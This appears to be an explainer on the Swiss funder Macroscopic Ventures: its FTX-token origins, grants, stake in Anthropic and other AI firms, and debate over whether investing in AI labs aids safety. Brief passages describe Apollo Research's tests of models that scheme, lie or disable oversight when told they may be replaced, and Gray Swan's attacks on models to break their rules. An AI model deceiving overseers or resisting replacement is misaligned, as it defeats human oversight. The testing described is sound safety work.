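# Macroscopic Ventures: Grants, Venture Investments and Stakes in AI Companies

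## What is Macroscopic Ventures, and where did its money come from?

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, that makes grants and buys stakes in companies. Its top priority is artificial intelligence, and it funds work on the dangers of advanced AI and on whether AI systems could have a welfare worth protecting. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Most of its early wealth came from one employee of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its investments include early shares in Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models.

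Macroscopic Ventures worries about advanced AI but owns part of a company building it. That calls for an explanation, and Macroscopic has published little about its reasoning. The public record on the funder consists largely of job advertisements, a volunteer-edited wiki, and press reports about a bankruptcy.

The Center became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good). Polaris probably became Macroscopic Ventures between December 2023, when the wiki's editors still used the Polaris name, and April 2025. The *Jonas Vollmer* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, part of an index to a popular blog, cites a post of 3 April 2025 that describes Vollmer as "a VC at Macroscopic Ventures".

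### Causes, grants and people

The organisation lists three areas of work in its own entry on the jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*. The first is AI, which it divides into governance, policy, welfare and "cooperative AI". The second is "societal long-term risks", by which it means fanatical ideologies and malevolent people in power. The third is animal welfare. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry of April 2026 adds some detail on method, such as using compute governance (rules about who gets the chips that AI needs) and information security to counter misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors.

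Macroscopic Ventures' values explain this mix. In *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement from about 2025, it asked applicants to share its "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering, above all severe suffering, over creating happiness. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal. Someone who holds both views will worry less about whether the future is as good as it could be and more about horrible outcomes, such as a war between powerful AI systems, a sadist ruling a state that no one can defeat, or vast numbers of suffering animal or digital minds.

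The grants on public record fit that reading. In May 2021 the Center committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems that act for different people or states can bargain, keep agreements and avoid ruinous conflict. The foundation calls the money a "philanthropic commitment", so it may not all have arrived at once. It planned to distribute the money through grants and scholarships and to run workshops and seminars, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. In September 2021 the Center committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help establish a Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

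Other past grantees on the EA Forum list are the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Institute for Law and AI, and New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. Macroscopic has also joined other funders in a call for research on digital sentience, or whether a computer system could have experiences. Before 2024, the wiki described it as funding fairly academic subjects, including decision theory, game theory and population ethics. Recent descriptions focus more on policy.

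Onlineinfo.ch, a site that republishes entries from the Swiss commercial register, lists Ruairi Donnelly as president of the board and David Althaus as vice-president. Althaus wrote a 2020 essay with Tobias Baumann on reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors, a topic that became one of the organisation's causes. The site also lists Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz as board members, and Vollmer as part of the management. The same names recur there at different addresses, so it may mix past entries with current ones. Kestenholz's role is better supported, because the *Operations Manager* advertisement names him as chief operating officer. By April 2026, Macroscopic Ventures was describing itself in another advertisement as a team of 14.

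### Grants that are spent, investments that may come back

A foundation makes a grant in the hope of producing research or a change in policy, and it gets no money back. An investment buys something the foundation can later sell, perhaps at a profit, and the proceeds can fund more grants. If a foundation puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups, and nine fail while the tenth returns twenty times its stake, the foundation ends up with $20 million to give away instead of $10 million. But it has waited years for the money, the work it might have funded in the meantime did not happen, and all ten start-ups could have failed.

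Foundations invest for different reasons. A foundation that fights malaria, for example, may hold a broad fund of company shares to get the highest return for a given risk, regardless of what the companies do. It may buy shares in a maker of mosquito nets, expecting a normal return but preferring to earn it from a business that serves its mission. Or it may lend at low interest to a vaccine start-up that no bank will finance, because it wants the vaccine and would accept a loss to get it.

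Impact investing means investing for both a financial return and a stated social benefit. The term covers both the net-maker and the vaccine loan, although the net-maker's investor may give up nothing and the vaccine lender may give up a lot. Telling them apart requires asking what the investor would have done if the return had been poor or the social benefit absent.

Macroscopic itself uses the term "impact investing". In its *Operations Manager* advertisement, it said it had allocated $30 million to "combined grantmaking and impact investing in 2025". Its Idealist listing describes both grants and investments as going to projects and people who help build a future "guided by reason and compassion". If these descriptions are accurate, financial return was not the only motive, at least for the investments in that budget.

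Neither statement gives a target return, the split between grants and investments, or any indication of whether Macroscopic would accept a lower return for the sake of its mission. The wording also dates from years after some of the purchases, so it is weak evidence of what the organisation was thinking when it bought into Anthropic under an earlier name. Macroscopic may well have an ordinary portfolio alongside its impact investments, because the duties in the same advertisement include "private investments" and relationships with brokers, which a foundation needs if it trades ordinary securities. Macroscopic does not say in these descriptions which of its holdings are impact investments.

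### The FTX tokens

In February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed, the Wall Street Journal reported where the money came from. The fullest summary is the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*.

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX created its own digital coin, FTT, for use on its platform. Some weeks before public trading in FTT began, the company offered to sell early employees tokens at 5 cents each. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTT, or about 11.2 million tokens at that price. At his request, FTX sent them to the charity he had co-founded. Trading opened at $1, and the charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens during 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still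 worked at FTX.

At the opening price the tokens were worth about $11.2 million, twenty times the salary Donnelly had given up for them. The Journal put the charity's assets much higher, at about $150 million. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that the charity sold at $1 and netted $150 million, which cannot be right, because raising that much from 11.2 million tokens would have required an average price of more than $13. According to CryptoPotato, the Journal reported that a majority of the wealth came from Donnelly's initial transfer. So the charity must have sold many of its tokens well above the opening price, made further gains with the proceeds, or both. The published accounts do not give a breakdown.

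Donnelly left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to spend more time on the charity, which began investing its new capital in AI companies.

In December 2022 the managers of the bankrupt FTX companies announced that they would arrange for the return of donations, and would sue recipients who refused for the money plus interest. If the tokens had been a gift from FTX, the charity could expect a demand. Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that they were unpaid wages which Donnelly had directed to charity, and "were not FTX's funds". Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from Halperin's law firm, adds that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct. Halperin also said that Donnelly had meant to donate part of his income since joining Alameda in 2017, and that a colleague at the two firms had given the charity FTT worth $30,000.

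Halperin was paid to take Donnelly's side, but the account is plausible. According to the Journal, the charity's own financial statements record the tokens as a grant that FTX sent at Donnelly's request, which is how it would look if an employer passed on part of someone's pay. But the reply doesn't address the discount. Only $562,000 of the $11.2 million was salary in any ordinary sense. The rest came from being allowed to buy at a twentieth of the price the public paid a few weeks later. A token nobody has yet traded might turn out to be worthless, and start-ups routinely pay early staff in cheap shares for this reason. Still, the charity's profit came from people who bought FTT on the open market.

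The charity was also a customer of FTX. When the exchange filed for bankruptcy, about $30 million of the charity's money, a fifth of its assets, was stuck in an account there. CryptoPotato reported that Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar, as creditors often do when they would rather have a little cash now than wait for a court. But CryptoSlate reported that the charity filed a motion to unlock the funds. The coverage stops in February 2023, and there seems to be no public report of how the claim ended. The bankruptcy court's files may show the outcome.

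### How large it is

Figures for the organisation's wealth vary by a factor of twelve, mostly because they refer to different dates. Earlier versions of the EA Forum wiki entry include several of these figures and cite a transparency page that the Center published in 2021.

| Date | Assets or equity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million | EA Forum, citing a review by the Center on Long-Term Risk |
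| Late May 2021 | about $350 million, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| September 2021 | about $550 million, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| July 2022 | about $200 million | EA Forum |
| February 2023 (date of report) | about $150 million, of which $30 million frozen | CryptoPotato, from the Wall Street Journal |

"Illiquid" means that the owner could not quickly turn the assets into cash. Cryptocurrency prices soared between late 2020 and the autumn of 2021 and fell steeply in the first half of 2022. I infer from the similar rise and fall in the table that much of the wealth may still have been in tokens, though a large private shareholding would also count as illiquid. Either way, the $550 million was a value on paper, and the Center could probably not have spent anything close to it. How generous the early grants look also depends on when the Center's assets are valued. The $15 million for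 the Cooperative AI Foundation was a third of what the Center had owned a few months before the promise, but about 4 per cent of what it owned on paper at the end of the month in which it made the promise.

According to the EA Forum wiki entry, Macroscopic gave around $30 million in grants in 2025. Macroscopic's own figure for that year is also $30 million, but it covers both grants and impact investments, and it is the amount allocated, not the amount paid out. The wiki's editors may have mistaken the combined budget for grants alone, or grants may have grown during the year, with the investments in addition. Macroscopic's own wording is the safer guide to what it planned, and there is no published account of what it paid out.

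In its recent advertisement, Macroscopic Ventures gave a much larger total for 2026, up to $100 million, again in grants and investments combined, and said it expected to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead". Granted AI, a directory of funders, lists this as $100 million in grants, which overstates what Macroscopic has promised, because the figure is a maximum and most of it could in principle go into shares.

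At that maximum pace, the $200 million of July 2022 would run out in two years, yet Macroscopic talks of growing. Either its assets have risen a great deal since 2022 or new donors have come in. It has not said publicly which, though a rise in the value of the early Anthropic shares is the obvious possible explanation.

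## Which AI companies has it bought stakes in, and how do they relate to its mission?

Macroscopic's best-known investment is Anthropic. A May 2026 archived copy of Macroscopic's investments page also lists five smaller companies and three organisations that invest in start-ups. All work in or around AI, but some are much closer to the foundation's causes than others. For example, one tests models for deception, while another rents out computing power to whoever needs it.

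### Anthropic

Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, invested in Anthropic within months of the company's founding. In May 2021, Anthropic announced raising $124 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also donates to AI safety research, led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were the Center, James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

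Anthropic had no product at the time. It wanted the money for research that needs a lot of computing power, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

In April 2022, Anthropic, by then a team of about 40, raised $580 million in its Series B to build infrastructure for large-scale experiments. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part. Of the investors Anthropic named in the first round, only Tallinn, McClave and the Center appeared again in the second.

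Neither announcement gives individual amounts. The FTX bankruptcy later revealed that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, had put about $500 million into the Series B, which leaves roughly $80 million for all the other investors, including the Center. No comparable limit is known for the Center's part of the $124 million Series A, which it shared with at least four other investors.

In 2021 Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company", a description that directly fits the Center's mission. But Anthropic now sells some of the most capable models in the world, and people who fear AI disagree about whether buying stakes in such companies speeds up AI development. Macroscopic has not published its reasons for either purchase.

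### What an early stake could be worth

Outsiders cannot value Macroscopic's stake without knowing the amount invested, but they can estimate what $1 million invested in the Series A would have become. The sums below are only an illustration, since the Center may have invested much more, or less.

Anthropic did not announce a valuation for the Series A, but a commonly reported figure is $550 million. At that valuation, $1 million bought 0.18 per cent of the company. That percentage was then diluted, meaning it shrank whenever Anthropic issued new shares to others. If dilution reduced the stake by 60 per cent, 0.073 per cent would remain, worth about $276 million at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion.

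Share data provide a check on both assumptions. According to Notice (2024), which compiles data on private companies from corporate filings and the press, Anthropic sold about 48.6 million Series A shares at $2.5656 each. In early 2023 it sold Series C shares at $11.2261 each, at a reported valuation of $4 billion, which implies about 356 million shares in total. About 127 million of those came from the Series B and Series C, so at most 229 million existed after the Series A. At $2.5656 each, they were worth at most $588 million. Anthropic probably also issued some shares to staff after the Series A, which would lower this figure slightly, so the reported $550 million looks about right.

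The 60 per cent dilution figure is too low, though. At the Series A price, $1 million bought about 390,000 shares. By early 2024 investors were paying about $30 a share at a valuation of $18.1 billion, which implies some 603 million shares. That $1 million stake had by then shrunk to 0.065 per cent, a dilution of 64 per cent, and Anthropic had yet to raise most of its money.

Much more dilution followed. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money (Anthropic, 2026), which diluted existing owners by nearly 7 per cent. In November it held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and sold other shares privately. Together the two sales raised $119.5 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Nearly all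 the shares were new, so existing owners were diluted by about another 8 per cent. There were other rounds in between, and Anthropic gave its staff a great many shares and options. For all of this combined, the table uses an assumed 40 per cent reduction in the stakes early investors still held in early 2024.

| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | Share of the company | Value of the original $1 million |
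|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $550 million (reported) | 0.18% | $1 million |
| Early 2024 | $18.1 billion | 0.065% | $12 million |
| IPO, November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | 0.039% (assumed) | about $580 million |
| Early December 2026 | about $2.2 trillion | 0.039% (assumed) | about $840 million |

The last figure rises to about $980 million if later dilution was 30 per cent and falls to about $700 million if it was 50 per cent. If the $1 million had been invested in the Series B instead, it would be worth less than a quarter as much, because those shares cost more than four times the Series A price.

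Dividing today's share price by the 2021 price gives the wrong answer, because Anthropic must have split its shares since early 2024, replacing each old share with several new ones. It offered shares to the public at $83, less than three times the early 2024 price, although the company was worth more than eighty times as much.

The valuation in the last row also needs explaining. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99 that day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at over $2 trillion during the day but only $1.27 trillion at the close. The closing price of $97.17 was only about 15 per cent below the peak, so the two valuations must be based on different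 share counts. The lower one probably leaves out shares that staff can still claim.

The shares had closed at $119.68 by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that price, the company is worth about $2.2 trillion if shares are counted as they were for the $1.5 trillion figure, or about $1.6 trillion by the narrower count.

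Even a small early stake could therefore explain Macroscopic's growing budget. If Macroscopic had bought $1 million of Series A shares and kept them all, they would now be worth more than the foundation's total paper assets at their 2021 peak. Shares bought for $10 million would be worth more than $8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a 2026 budget of at most $100 million. But a foundation may spend slowly, and until November it could not sell such shares on an exchange.

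### What remains private about the Anthropic stake

It is unclear whether Macroscopic has sold any of its shares. The EA Forum wiki lists the Series A and Series B among Macroscopic's "past investments", which could mean that it has sold those shares. More likely it means that Macroscopic bought them in the past, since the same entry also lists "past grants". Macroscopic could have sold privately before the IPO, as shareholders in start-ups sometimes do when the company allows it.

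It could also have sold shares in the IPO itself. Under the preliminary terms, Anthropic would sell about 801 million of the 825 million shares offered, and existing shareholders would sell the other 24 million, less than 3 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before an IPO, do not mention Macroscopic under any of its names. The later pages of such a filing normally have to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares or are selling in the offering. Five per cent of the whole company would have been worth about $75 billion at the IPO, so Macroscopic could own a very valuable stake without appearing anywhere in the filing. A listing in the table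 of sellers would show that Macroscopic had sold shares, but little could be inferred from its absence.

Shareholders who did not sell in Anthropic's IPO may have to wait to resell restricted shares. An amendment to the filing sets the earliest resale dates, with more shares becoming eligible over time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Macroscopic may therefore still be unable to sell some of its stake.

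The class of Macroscopic's Anthropic shares is not public either. Anthropic now has Class A shares, with one vote each, and Class N shares, which carry the same right to profits but generally no vote. Anthropic describes the owners of Class N shares as primarily business partners, so an early financial investor like Macroscopic more likely has Class A shares.

The difference matters little in practice, because a small shareholder cannot expect its vote to change the outcome. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally chooses the majority of the board.

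### Companies that test or protect AI models

After Anthropic, the two companies on the list with the clearest link to Macroscopic's mission are Apollo Research and Gray Swan.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether AI models "scheme", meaning they pursue a goal of their own while hiding it from the people in charge. Apollo typically gives a model a task and some reason to deceive, such as a hint that its operators plan to replace it, and then checks whether it lies or tries to disable its oversight. AI companies can use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release. Macroscopic's short list of AI topics does not mention scheming, but the fit is close, because rules about dangerous models are of little use unless someone can identify those models.

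Apollo began as a nonprofit in 2023 and has since become a company. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so Macroscopic must have acquired its stake during or after the change, unless it made an earlier loan or payment that later turned into shares.

This history also shows how grants and investments can overlap. If donors fund a nonprofit's research for several years and it then becomes a company, investors who buy shares in it profit partly from work the donors paid for. A foundation that is both donor and investor may get back some of the money it gave away, which seems harmless, but it also has a reason to favour grantees that could become profitable companies over those that never will. The EA Forum's short list of past grants doesn't include Apollo, and there is no public sign that Macroscopic has both given Apollo money and bought its shares.

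Gray Swan is a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. It sells automated tests that attack a customer's AI system to find weak points, and software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It also runs public contests with prizes for getting models to break their rules.

Gray Swan's work relates to misuse, one of Macroscopic's main concerns. The company makes it harder for someone to get past a chatbot's safeguards and use it to help build a weapon. Much of its work is probably more mundane, such as stopping a shop's chatbot from giving away customers' data, but the methods are largely the same.

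Macroscopic has thus bought into both a maker of AI models and companies that test such models, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

### Forecasting, computing power and training

The link is looser for the other three companies, and what follows about their value to the mission is inference.

FutureSearch sells AI-generated research and forecasts. A customer might ask how much revenue a company will have next year, and the software will search for evidence, assess it and give an estimate with reasons. Better forecasts could help a foundation or a government prepare for advanced AI, and people at FutureSearch contributed to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. But an investment firm could use the same product to choose shares. The link to Macroscopic's mission is indirect, and how much good FutureSearch does will depend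 on its customers.

The San Francisco Compute Company runs a market for computing power. Training an AI model takes many specialised chips working together, and the firms that own them have often preferred to rent them out for a year or more at a time. On this market, customers can rent a large group of chips for a much shorter period and resell any time they don't need. This helps university researchers and small safety groups, who may need a lot of computing power for a week and none for the next month, and it also helps everyone else who trains AI models.

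The company may also be relevant to Macroscopic's interest in compute governance, since a marketplace's customer checks could help identify suspicious buyers. But rapid trading of chip time might make it harder to trace who is training what. Macroscopic does not seem to have publicly stated its reasons for this investment.

RunRL sells a platform for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. The customer supplies tasks and a rule for scoring answers. The model tries many answers, and the platform adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. A safety researcher might use this to train a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and a software firm might use it to train a better programming assistant. The platform works equally well for both, and it makes models more capable at whatever the customer rewards. Of the companies listed, RunRL has the weakest visible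 connection to Macroscopic's causes. Macroscopic may simply have expected to make money from the investment.

There seems to be no public record of when Macroscopic invested in any of these five smaller companies, in which round, or how much it paid.

### Funds that back other start-ups

Macroscopic also invests through other organisations, including Halcyon Ventures and Seldon Lab. Halcyon Ventures is a venture fund that concentrates on AI safety and security, and it has a nonprofit sister organisation that makes grants. Seldon Lab runs a programme that gives money, advice and contacts to very young companies that want to make advanced AI safer. The purpose of both relates directly to Macroscopic's mission, although its money reaches the companies indirectly.

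Mythos Ventures is a fund with a broader interest in technology for an age of advanced AI. It is unrelated to Anthropic's Mythos models, despite the shared name. Macroscopic is a limited partner, so it supplies money and the fund's managers choose the companies. The fund's link to Macroscopic's mission is indirect, since a start-up can suit the fund well without doing anything for AI governance or welfare.

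Macroscopic has its own investment staff, but its team is small, and finding good start-ups takes time and contacts. Investing through funds leaves that work to others and spreads the risk over many companies. But it gives Macroscopic less control, and fund managers normally charge fees. Outsiders also find it harder to tell what Macroscopic owns, because each fund has its own portfolio, which may include companies that Macroscopic would not have chosen itself.

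### What the list leaves out

Macroscopic calls its published list a selection, so the nine names are not the whole portfolio. It has not explained how it chose them. It may have left out failures, companies that wanted privacy, or ordinary investments with no link to its mission.

Commercial databases don't fill the gap. Fundable, which tracks start-up investors, lists one investment by Macroscopic and has no record of it leading a round. These databases rely heavily on announcements, in which start-ups often name the lead investor and leave out smaller ones.

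Every company on the list is connected to AI. None works mainly on animal welfare, and apart from Gray Swan's work against misuse, none has an obvious connection to fanatical ideologies or malevolent rulers. Grants may suit those causes better, since it is hard to see how a company could make a profit by keeping malevolent people out of power. But the list is a selection, so it could also have left out companies that work on these causes.

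An American private foundation would have to disclose more, because its annual tax return is public and lists its investments. Swiss nonprofits generally don't have to disclose their investments publicly, so Macroscopic can decide how much of its portfolio to reveal.

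## Does buying into an AI company help or harm safety?

Most of the public argument about this question is by and about other investors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A. Macroscopic has not published a full case, so outsiders can't tell which of the reasons below persuaded it. But it bought into the same round as Tallinn and shares many of his worries about AI, so his reasons are a sensible place to start.

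The effect on safety depends a lot on additional capital, the part of an investment that the company would not have raised from someone else. If another investor would have bought the same shares on the same terms, the company has no extra money to spend, and the funder gets the profits. Defenders of these investments tend to think that additional capital is small, while critics think it is larger, or that the early investors gave Anthropic something more useful than money.

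### Displacing other investors

Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups by April 2023, including Anthropic and DeepMind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He hoped to steer AI towards safety, and said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

Safety-concerned funders can displace other investors only when a funding round is limited in size. If a start-up wants to raise only $100 million and these funders supply all of it, a venture fund that wants growth above all else has to stay out, and the founders come under less pressure to rush out a product. This effect may last only until the next round. If the start-up will take whatever anyone offers, money from safety-concerned funders just adds to the total.

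Tallinn has since said that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, the first backers let Anthropic start with less commercial pressure, which had some value. But by the spring of 2023 the company had taken $300 million from Google, more than twice its Series A, and Amazon later invested billions.

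By then Tallinn had decided that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded had signed it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. One unsigned letter is weak evidence that ownership makes no difference, and Tallinn still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than its rivals. According to Semafor, he worried more that the labs were moving so fast that even conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. He had been ambivalent from the start, because founding another AI company was also "proliferation" and might speed up the competition.

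### Returns that pay for grants

A simpler reason to invest is to have more money to give away. In about 2024, the Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation took a combined $5 million stake in Anthropic. By 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, it was worth about 30 times as much, which is around $150 million. Macroscopic bought its first shares about three years before the foundations did, at a much lower price.

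But the profit helps only if the funder can find good uses for it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also works on decision theory, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He says he doesn't regret it, even though the shares have risen several hundredfold. Dai finds it hard to identify people whose work he trusts to do more good than harm, and he has often regretted earlier attempts to support others. He thinks the investment would be justified only if the grants it funded were clearly beneficial overall.

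Someone who shares Dai's view of grants should care little about the size of the return. Macroscopic presumably doesn't share that view, since it plans to keep expanding its budget. Tallinn also gives on a large scale, though he admits it is often unclear whether a project will help or hurt.

The money may also come too late. Tallinn says that holding shares he cannot easily sell limits how much he can donate, and that investing first and giving later works badly if advanced AI arrives very soon.

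### Influence over the company

Shareholders can question a company's managers, and the leader of a funding round can often get a board seat. Tallinn, the largest safety-concerned investor in the Anthropic round, didn't take one. Semafor reported that he instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser served on the board for a few years and left in 2024.

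Smaller investors could expect less influence. Dai recalls that people like him would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company that holds shares on behalf of several investors, and that its manager would have cast all the votes. Anthropic said that start-ups commonly do this. Dai accepted that, but it did not ease his worries about how Anthropic would be governed. It is not publicly known whether Macroscopic invested this way, but even with its own vote, it could not outvote the founders.

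A small shareholder may gain information. ImpactAlpha credits the three foundations' stake with giving them "greater visibility into the industry", which could help them choose better grants. But knowing what a company does gives an investor little power to change it, and an investor who depends on the managers' goodwill for information has a reason not to annoy them.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most when the problem a funder works on is worst. The theory comes from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran. Foundations usually either ignore what their companies do or sell their shares in companies that work against their mission. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), Roth Tran argued that some foundations may do better to hold extra shares in such companies. For example, a foundation that fights climate change could hold oil shares. If the world burns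 more oil than expected, the damage will be worse, but the foundation will have more money to fight it. This works only if the company's returns rise with the activity the foundation opposes, a condition given in Roth Tran's 2016 working paper.

Here is how it might work for AI, using invented numbers. A funder has $10 million. AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a dollar of grants does three units of good if it is fast and one if it is slow. An index fund, which holds a broad mix of company shares, doubles the money either way. AI shares turn it into $35 million if progress is fast and $5 million if it is slow, so they also yield $20 million on average. But grants funded by the AI shares do 55 million units of good on average, over a third more than the 40 million from grants funded by the index fund, because the AI shares yield more money when each dollar does more good.

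The result depends heavily on the assumption that grants do more good when AI progress is fast. Tallinn thinks the world needs his philanthropy more in that case, but greater need doesn't mean that grants can achieve more. If AI moves too quickly for researchers to finish their work or governments to pass laws, a dollar might do only half as much good as when progress is slow. The index fund would then produce 15 million units and the AI shares about 11 million.

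In an interview with the American Economic Association, Roth Tran called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and said it was not an argument against divestment in general. The strategy suits a foundation that concentrates on one problem. It could suit Macroscopic, whose top priority is AI, but AI shares are a poor hedge for Macroscopic's work on animal welfare.

Mission hedging also gives no reason to buy shares directly from an AI company. A share bought on Nasdaq is just as good a hedge as one bought from Anthropic, and the money goes to the previous owner, whereas money paid in the Series A went straight to Anthropic. Heavy buying on an exchange might push up the share price, which would make it cheaper for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares, but a small foundation would barely affect the price. Anthropic was not listed in 2021, but a funder could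 have bought listed shares in Google's parent company or the chipmaker Nvidia.

### How much harm would outweigh the profit?

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder puts $10 million into an AI company and expects to get back $40 million. An index fund would return $20 million, so the funder expects the AI investment to provide an extra $20 million for grants.

Suppose only 10 per cent of the $10 million investment, or $1 million, is additional capital, because someone else would have supplied the rest. Some of that $1 million may speed up dangerous AI. The purchase is a mistake only if each additional dollar does more harm than $20 of grants can repair. In general, the break-even point is the difference between the two return multiples (here 4 minus 2) divided by the additional share (here 0.1).

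| Share of the investment that is additional | Additional capital | Break-even point, per additional dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $20 of grants |
| 50% | $5 million | $4 of grants |
| 100% | $10 million | $2 of grants |

In hindsight, the figures for Anthropic are far more extreme. If a Series A investment has grown about 800-fold, as the rough estimates above suggest, the break-even point is about $8,000 of grants at an additional share of 10 per cent, and $1,600 at 50 per cent. But nobody could have counted on such a return in 2021. The harm and the return are also linked, because the shares are worth so much only if Anthropic has become one of the leaders of the race that its early backers feared.

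The calculation also assumes that grants can repair the harm. If the extra speed contributed to a catastrophe, no amount of grant money afterwards would make up for it. The calculation also leaves out whatever good the company does with the extra money, such as safety research.

### What if every like-minded investor did the same?

A single funder can reasonably assume that somebody else will buy the shares if it doesn't, but ten funders who all assume this may together supply most of a round that would have been much smaller without them. If a funder reasons as though it were choosing for all like-minded investors, the additional share might be 50 per cent, and the break-even point would fall from $20 to $4.

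Functional decision theory supports this kind of reasoning. Under this theory, agents should choose as if they were deciding the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, so that anyone who reasons the same way will make the same choice. Under causal decision theory, the more standard view, they should consider only what their own action will cause.

In an online exchange in 2025, Tallinn conceded that the criticism of his investments has force under functional decision theory, and cited Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and noted that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed similar policies. He was open to changing it, but said any improvement had to take account of three things: prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and venture capitalists would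 probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't; the amount he gives away rises with his wealth; and his giving matters more if AI progresses faster. The first is a claim that the additional share is low, the second is the case for returns, and the third is mission hedging.

Dai replied that he did not want to base his argument on functional decision theory. He was unsure how to apply it in practice, and suspected that human decisions are hardly correlated in the way it requires. Two investors may differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their opinion of a company's founders, so one refusing doesn't mean that the other will. Dai had refused mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour. Tallinn apologised for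 misdescribing Dai's view, and explained that he used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

I think Dai is right that the argument doesn't need functional decision theory. The Series A had few investors, several of them moved in the same circles, and Tallinn led the round. If he had publicly refused and explained why, some of the others might have refused too because they had heard his reasons. This ordinary causal influence could make the additional share higher for Tallinn than for a small investor whom nobody was watching. Macroscopic, then a little-known foundation, was probably closer to the small investor.

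### Did the early backers speed up the race?

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has made the longest public argument that supporting Anthropic harmed safety. In Ellen's view, Anthropic's founders were already acting as "moderate accelerationists" when they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. People worried about AI then supported them with money, recruits and goodwill, and Anthropic went on to compete with OpenAI on model capabilities. Ellen points out that in October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen thinks the safety community should have coordinated to stop another such company from starting.

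Ellen openly presented this as a one-sided case, and an Anthropic employee replied that many of its factual claims were wrong. The part about OpenAI is also little evidence about the investors, because investing in 2021 could not have caused what the founders had done before then. Ellen also did not think that Anthropic's releases up to 2024 were major advances on what rivals already had, but that defence is weaker now that Anthropic is one of the leaders. ImpactAlpha reported that in 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model after finding that the model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them within hours. No regulator required this. The episode supports both sides, since Anthropic built a dangerous model and then held it back at its own expense.

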